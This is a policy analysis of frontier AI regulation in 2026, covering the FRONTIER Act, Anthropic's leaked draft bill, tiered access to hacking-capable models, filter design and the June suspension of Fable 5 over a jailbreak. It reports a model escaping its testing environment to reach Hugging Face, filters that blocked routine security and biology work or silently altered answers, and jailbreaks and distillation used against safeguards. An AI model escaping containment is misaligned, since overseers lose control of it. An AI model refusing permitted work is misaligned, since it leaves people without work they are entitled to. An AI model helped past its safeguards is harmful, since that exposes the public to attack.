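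The FAA expects the manufacturer of a large passenger aircraft to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure because they understand how metal fatigues and how often components fail. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for a frontier model. Amodei's proposal is milder than aviation law in one respect. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator approves the design, while under his plan a model would go on sale after testing unless the government stepped in.

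Aviation also shows how a regulator can come to depend on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Testers who depend on AI developers for fees, access or future jobs could also be reluctant to fail a model. Inspecting the testers would reduce this problem. Axios expected critics to add that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A high compute threshold would reduce that risk, because a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP can probably afford a test.

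A regulator that reviews every model itself may be too slow. If five companies each submit six models a year and each review takes one team 30 days, the reviews would take 900 team-days a year and occupy at least three full-time teams, even if submissions are evenly spaced. Reviewing significant updates would add to the work. The main argument for using private testers is that they could supply extra teams quickly, despite the risk that they will be too lenient with their clients.

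### The FRONTIER Act

Critics most often compare Anthropic's later draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill combines disclosure, testing and a power to block. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would not cover Heron. Covered developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. Those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register.

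The registration resembles a licence because large developers may not operate a frontier model without it. But developers only have to provide names, addresses, owners and contacts and pay a fee, and the official who receives the registration does not assess the model. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small sum for a company of that size.

The largest developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. These verifiers would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. Their work would cover the company's internal use of its models as well as products for sale.

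The verifier judges whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is similar to the one in the earlier worked example, where the break-even chance of a model being unsafe was 4.8%. In that example, one in 73 models that pass the good test is unsafe (1.4%), so a model that passes meets the standard. Five in 77 models that pass the weak test are unsafe (6.5%), so a model that passes still falls short. A verifier therefore needs to know how good its tests are, but it will rarely have figures like these.

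Failing to meet the verifier's standard would not by itself stop a release. The verifier would recommend repairs, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the response. The bill's penalties cover offences such as refusing access and misreporting, but not failing to meet the standard. The verifier must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours, only if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident. A model that could help someone build a weapon over the next two years might fail the verifier's standard, yet a lawyer could argue that no catastrophe was imminent.

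The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. An order could apply to the whole model or only to particular users and purposes, so officials could disable the virology functions and leave the rest running. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The company can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Fines can reach $10 million a day. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which would make it harder to use export controls again as they were used against Anthropic.

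The bill includes several safeguards against industry capture of testers. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to show that they are independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors would report on that independence every year. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it assessed proved unsafe, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to raise problems. But each developer would still choose its own verifier, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. This protection from lawsuits may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, but it makes loss of the licence the main penalty for careless work.

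The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first suitable one. If officials and companies used all the time allowed, assessments would start more than 18 months after the bill became law. Even so, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, which was based on a full reading of the 269-page June draft behind the bill, called it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

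### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The FRONTIER Act sets nearly the same threshold of harm, so the dispute was mostly about procedure.

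Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that outside evaluators would assess the models under Anthropic's draft bill, but would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft was weaker than the company's published position, because Amodei's June essay had proposed that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators.

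To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court with a detailed case separate from the evaluators' findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would be unlikely to overlook that harm, because the government would have to allege a catastrophe to bring a case, but the wording would favour release in a close case.

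Anthropic has a serious reason to want a judge involved. The government had forced it to withdraw two models four months earlier, and an official who can block a release without a judge can use that power to punish a critic. Hashim accepts that this experience shaped the draft, but thinks the company put its own protection ahead of the public's. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same danger by letting the Secretary act first and requiring a hearing and court review soon afterwards. That seems better when delay could be disastrous, because a company that is wrongly suspended loses some weeks of sales but cannot take back dangerous weights it publishes during a court case.

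Safety advocates also complained that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. Only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. LawAI found the same fault in SB 1047, and Amodei has warned that fixed lists of requirements soon miss the largest risks. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

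*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted, including newer ideas about pacing. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds that a circulated bill becomes the starting point for negotiation, so offering weak terms has consequences even if the bill's author wants stronger ones.

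The table compares these schemes with SB 1047.

| Scheme | Who tests | Who bears the burden of proof | Who can block | On what standard | What appeal exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer; outsiders audit compliance yearly | Attorney general, in a lawsuit | A court | Failure to take reasonable care against critical harm | Ordinary court appeals |
| EU AI Act | Developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission may test too | Developer must show compliance; the Commission must justify an order | European Commission | Breach of duties or serious concern about systemic risk | EU courts |
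| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Nobody, under the order | None for blocking; a secret cyber threshold for review | None |
| Amodei's June proposal | Government agency or authorised private evaluators | Unsettled | Government | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Unspecified protection against arbitrary decisions |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier that the developer hires | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Fast hearing, then federal courts |
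| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluator that certifies itself | Commerce Department | A federal court | Imminent catastrophic risk, weighed against the harm of an order | A judge decides before any order |

Under all six schemes, a developer that has met its filing duties can release a model unless somebody acts to stop it. Critics who call these schemes licensing are therefore wrong about their legal form, although informal pressure from the American government may have a similar effect to licensing. The schemes are poorly suited to a model whose danger is uncertain and whose release nobody can reverse. Requiring permission only for that kind of release, including the publication of very capable weights, would affect far fewer models than a general licence.

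### What happens to state laws

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both displace state laws on catastrophic AI risk, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They would leave state laws on child safety and many other subjects in place. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of rules. This argument has some merit because a company trains one model for the whole country, and separate audits by fifty states would mostly repeat one another.

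The objection is that Congress might replace working state laws with a weaker national one and then neglect to improve it. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing many state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, because officials could update the requirements for safety frameworks and verifiers. State attorneys general could also choose to receive companies' reports and sue over violations. However, officials could raise the bill's thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

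Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than under existing law. In its June framework, quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic being a good citizen or pushing ideology?*, the company had written that displacing state law should be "surgical". Cimino conceded that the draft's language on this point was "not precise enough".

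An expiry date would be a simple safeguard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, which would have displaced state laws for three years. Companies would get uniform rules for a time, and Congress would have to review the evidence again or let states resume regulating. The summary of the July bill mentions no such limit.

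Congress had not settled these questions by autumn. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to strengthen its wording after an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and reached Hugging Face. A test just before public release could not have prevented the escape, because it happened while the company was still testing the model. The bill would let the Secretary restrict internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so routine containment during training and testing would need a rule that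 applies earlier.

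## Limiting who may use a powerful model

A model too dangerous to offer to everyone may still be worth offering to the people who defend power stations. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and chooses who may send requests and what they may ask for. Many conditions that a regulator might attach to a release depend on this arrangement. For example, a regulator can reserve Heron's hacking abilities for vetted customers only if the company can tell those customers from everyone else.

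### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it for disinformation, spam and impersonation. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. This "staged release" gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. But in August, before OpenAI released the full model, two computer science graduates announced that they had reproduced it with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

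OpenAI could not reverse any of these stages because each one released weights to the public. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights private and let approved customers send requests to its servers. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. He argued that a developer has to control both how people use the model and whether they can modify or reverse-engineer it. A customer who can retrain the model, for example, can make it ignore a rule against writing malware.

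Keeping a model's weights private does not fully prevent copying. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts to do this, and warns that the copies can circulate without adequate safeguards.

### One model, two products

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. On 2 June the company added 150 more organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In announcing the expansion, Anthropic wrote that it did not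 yet have safeguards strong enough for a public release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

A week later it decided its own were ready. On 9 June it released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, without the filters on hacking.

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers during a conversation. When one of them detects hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. As a result, Fable 5 is only about as capable as Opus 4.8 at hacking, according to Anthropic's technical documentation. A harmless user whom the filter wrongly stops still gets a competent answer, so the developer can use a broader filter.

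Anthropic sorts security requests into four classes. It prohibits some outright, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a water system. It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. It allows much of the lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and it intends to allow plainly harmless work such as debugging. Filters help least with the high-risk class, because a thief and a tester hired by a bank may type the same request. They differ in who they are and what the bank has authorised.

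Attackers can also divide a job into pieces that look innocent, or spread it over several accounts. To look for such patterns, Anthropic required customers of both new models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. This is a problem for a hospital or law firm with confidential records. By September the company was developing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Until the system was ready, it let eligible businesses use the next public version without any retention, which meant giving up some of its monitoring of them.

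### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this range of blocked requests the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a slightly disguised harmful request is still likely to be blocked, and an attacker who finds a small gap in the filter may reach only harmless material.

Because harmful requests are rare, widening a filter blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are attempts at serious harm. A narrow filter stops 90 of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000. A wide filter stops 99 and wrongly blocks 4%, or about 40,000. The wide filter therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 35,000 more harmless ones. It is worth using if one harmful answer is at least 3,900 times as bad as sending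 one harmless request to a weaker model. Help with a pandemic virus easily meets that standard, but help with defacing a website probably does not, so the filter should be wider for some subjects than for others. Anthropic's filter was widest in biology, where it blocked nearly every query at launch.

At launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could still be much higher for a few professions. If security and biology specialists accounted for 4% of sessions and the filters triggered in all of those sessions, the overall rate could still be below 5%. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response among the uses that its filters are not meant to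 block.

The government suspended both models in June over a technique for getting around the filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August, mostly by letting through medical and educational questions. With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, users of the company's programming tool saw about 60% fewer security interventions per session, partly because the company now let the public model look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them.

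The number of harmful requests that get through is harder to estimate. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of forbidden help, and none succeeded before launch. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress toward one in a short trial. These results show that breaking the filters takes skill and time, but they don't measure how often real misuse succeeds, because attackers who succeed will not report it.

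### Sorting users into tiers

Anthropic chose the first partners for Project Glasswing and has since added programmes to which people can apply. Its Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access since 6 October. To join, an organisation has to verify its identity, describe its security work and attest that it has the security controls required for the level it wants. A parallel life sciences programme lets approved researchers use the model with looser biology filters and the other filters in place. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both programmes as the routes to its most capable model for security and biology.

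Checking a customer once does not prevent later misuse, because an employee may turn dishonest or a criminal may steal an approved company's password. The attestation addresses this by making the customer's own security a condition of access, but the developer still has to monitor how the account is used.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also has three levels, which Claw Times describes for GPT-5.5. For the top level, OpenAI trained a separate, more permissive variant of the model, while Anthropic changes the filters around a single model. The more permissive variant is more dangerous if stolen, but Anthropic's approach carries a similar risk because stolen weights would come without the filters.

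| Version | Who may use it | Security work on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | Ordinary coding and repairs; riskier requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Finding flaws and testing attacks, for defence |
| GPT-5.5 | The public | Whatever the standard safeguards allow |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Code review, malware analysis, checking repairs |
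| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Simulated attacks and controlled tests of exploits |

OpenAI argues that tiered access lets more people use its models. When the company was offering an earlier model, Claw Times reported that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the tiers would let small organizations such as local water utilities use advanced security tools. A utility with two technicians might pass a simple identity check even though it would never be invited to join a consortium of large companies, but it might not have time to use the tools.

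### How Washington came to influence the choice

At first the companies chose their own users. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic went ahead with the expansion in June, in consultation with the government.

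The administration went further with OpenAI. On 25 June, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day by releasing a preview to about 20 companies and said it hoped to release the model broadly within weeks.

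Accounts differ on how much the government controlled. In a public statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". According to The Decoder, Sam Altman wrote in an internal memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI did not name the partners or say what kinds of organisation they were, and it said it did not want such control to become usual, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

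Also on 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted American cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed offline for a few more days (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Restoring Mythos 5 first, even though it has fewer filters, makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of a few users more than the filters on a model open to everyone.

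In July, CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let a central government body decide which partners get new models, and that companies would need its approval before including any partner in a launch, according to Quartz (2026). Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes an official who disagreed, telling reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be technically true if companies feel no freer to refuse the programme than they do the voluntary review.

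There is a good argument for involving officials, because intelligence agencies know things about hostile groups that no company does, and a government can put a water authority ahead of a better-paying bank. But the administration kept both its list of "trusted partners" and its review framework secret, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Without the list or the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether an applicant failed because of poor security or poor political connections. RUSI, a British defence institute, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about who may use these models are quietly being taken out of open politics.

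### What defenders did with their head start

The strongest results come from organisations that maintain their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

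Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects. People checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious and confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, 1,094 of them serious. By 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. That count came early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

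More time led to fewer fixes than one might expect. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger after about five months. Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 had a recorded fix. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. VulnCheck sells competing information about software flaws, but anyone can check the ledger.

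Maintainers had received about 2,100 reports that the ledger did not show as fixed. As a rough estimate, clearing them would take more than four years at the rate of 202 fixes in five months, or nearly two years if the higher count of 421 is right. AI tools that write repairs may speed this up. More than 23,000 findings had not reached the ledger, and anyone who stole the list of them would learn of weaknesses that the software's owners don't know about.

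In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls the project a "fantastic PR move", denies that the restricted model, Mythos, finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds details. Mozilla's experience is evidence that Mythos does find flaws better, though Mozilla compared it with only one older Claude model and not with rivals. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks, which test the ability to use flaws as well as find them. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, since outsiders cannot inspect flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

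Early access therefore gave a useful lead to organisations with engineers ready to act. The earlier model, in which defenders usually gained from going first, leaves out most of what happened to organisations without such engineers. Paying maintainers to make repairs might now improve security more than giving the AI model to another hundred companies.

### Who is left out

Foreign organisations have the least secure position. Glasswing covered more than fifteen countries by June, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access. But when Mythos 5.1 appeared in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. Britain's AI Security Institute was also reportedly left out of pre-release testing, for the first time with an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access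 to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Three months earlier, the institute had made progress toward breaking Fable 5's filters in a brief trial, so excluding it makes the model less safe for Americans too.

According to Anthropic's guidance, independent researchers can apply to its security programme, but individuals get only the level called "Defense". This restriction hurts security research, where outsiders working alone have found many important flaws. It is understandable, though, because a developer can check a company's offices and contracts, and an individual may have neither.

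Biologists have waited longest for access. The same experiment can help make a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on snake venom. In August the public model still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it was of little use for professional drug research. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme.

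Fable 5 launched with a limit on some questions about AI research that altered the model's behaviour without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised this, and Anthropic quickly replaced the limit with a visible one, like its other filters. A hidden limit is worse than a refusal because a scientist may publish a poor result without knowing that the model's answers had been altered. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who thinks that concentrating such abilities in a few hands slows science and does more harm than good.

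### How long restriction lasts, and the case for open weights

Controlled access limits attackers only until somebody publishes a comparable model. Anthropic warned in June that systems with similar hacking abilities could be widely available, including to criminals, within six to 12 months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*. When the company re-examined the flaws that Fable 5 had revealed before its suspension, it found that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could already identify the same ones. A filter on Fable 5 therefore inconvenienced defenders without keeping flaws of that kind from attackers.

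Access rules give defenders time to prepare, and the value of that time differs greatly from one danger to another. Suppose an open-weight model as capable as Heron appears eight months after it. A browser company that needs two months to find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes would finish six months early. A hospital whose scanners get an update every 18 months would still be exposed when the open-weight model appears. In biology, where there is nothing to patch, the eight months help only if governments use them, for example by making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

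The events of 2026 strengthened the case for open weights. Customers in the United States and abroad lost access to Fable 5 within hours because of a dispute in Washington. A company running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected, and would not have had to accept 30 days of data retention. Lee could have done his forensic work on an open model without interference from a filter, and British officials could have tested one without an invitation. When providers of closed models turn away legitimate users, they give them a good reason to switch to open models, which those users' money and skill then help improve.

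Publishing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5 would still be dangerous today. No classifier would block attackers, and everyone would get access at once, when maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of thousands of flaws. A somewhat weaker model would serve most users who need an open model for privacy or independence, since they rarely need the strongest hacking abilities.

A developer could delay publishing a model's weights instead of withholding them permanently. Defenders would get the model first, the public would get a filtered version next, and the developer would publish the weights once other widely available models could do the same harm. Anthropic already applies this reasoning in its draft scale of jailbreak severity. A technique that led a model to Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been rated serious in December 2021 but would score zero now, because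 every scanner detects the flaw.

That test lets the least careful developer determine when everyone else may release a dangerous model. Once one company anywhere publishes such a model, every other company can say that its own release adds no risk. This may be tolerable for hacking tools, which attackers will get eventually, because defenders can use the time before then to prepare. But if a model could help a small group start a pandemic, the first reckless release would impose that risk on everyone, and no access rule in a single country can prevent that.

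## Withdrawing a model after release

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it from all users at once. Conditional policies rely on this power because each earlier step can fail. A test may miss a dangerous ability, someone may break the filters, or a vetted customer may turn out to be a criminal. If nobody could withdraw the model, regulators would have to be far stricter before release.

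Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in Heron six months after it goes on sale. A recall then needs a rule for which discoveries justify withdrawal and a standard for the evidence. The official who gives the order needs a legal basis, and the order must state its scope, such as the whole model or only its hacking functions. The company also needs to know the conditions for restoring the model. When the US government first forced frontier models offline, in June 2026, the two sides disagreed about the evidence, and nobody had settled the other requirements in advance.

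### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model, a filtered one for the public called Fable 5 and a less restricted one for vetted partners called Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the following days from interviews with people on several sides. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. At their suggestion, he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

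At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The deadline passed with the models still online. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Breaking the order could bring criminal penalties.

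The order left American citizens and permanent residents free to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and answering a French student in Boston would have counted as an unlicensed export. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and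 Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. It had been available to the public for three days before being withdrawn for more than 18 days.

### The government's evidence

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to a summary by We Got This Covered, a senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

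Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models (S&P Global, 2026).

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut that company off when asked. According to The Next Web's *US lifts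 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the claim of a Chinese connection rests on anonymous sources. If the suspected connection did matter, the two sides were partly arguing about different things, and testing the jailbreak could not have settled the dispute.

### Anthropic's evidence

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details and that the only evidence offered was verbal. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing models for faults this small would stop nearly all releases by every developer, since nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak.

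Anthropic reported on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. When the company gave the same task to eight weaker models, all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. It also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and considered both sets extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for Kessler, who had named CAISI as the source of the government's assessments, though CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic.

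If these results are right, the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. The results are weaker evidence of what the same jailbreak might have produced on harder targets, where Fable 5's underlying model is much better than Haiku. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those stronger abilities, but outsiders cannot check this without the report.

### Outside reviewers

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who wrote that she appeared to be its only outside reader, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Moussouris called for the government to lift the controls, arguing that defenders needed the models to find flaws before attackers did. Her opinion deserves weight because she had read the evidence, although Anthropic chose her to review it.

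She also signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, which eventually drew more than 100 supporters. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the letter called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Most of the signatories can't have read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what defenders lost than of how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic disagrees with part of the letter and describes Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model.

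### The terms of return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June records Anthropic's commitments to look actively for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, notes that the detailed terms are secret. Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change".

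Anthropic's own announcement is more specific:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company engineers working alongside them.
- Officials will hear quickly about serious jailbreaks, and will see the company's reports on attackers before publication.
- The company will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
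- It will help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It added the new filter and set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Both measures are useful, but earlier testing alone would probably not have prevented the dispute. Testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the two sides had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak found afterwards.

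### How export law reached a hosted model

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to India, called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once, without public consultation. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

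The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Whether these powers cover a chatbot depends on what the company exports when it answers a question. Rozenshtein argues that the weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect only certain employees. Some of those employees might be needed to repair the fault. He thinks the answers might also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for something like attack software. But the letter named the models rather than particular answers.

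The Commerce Department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

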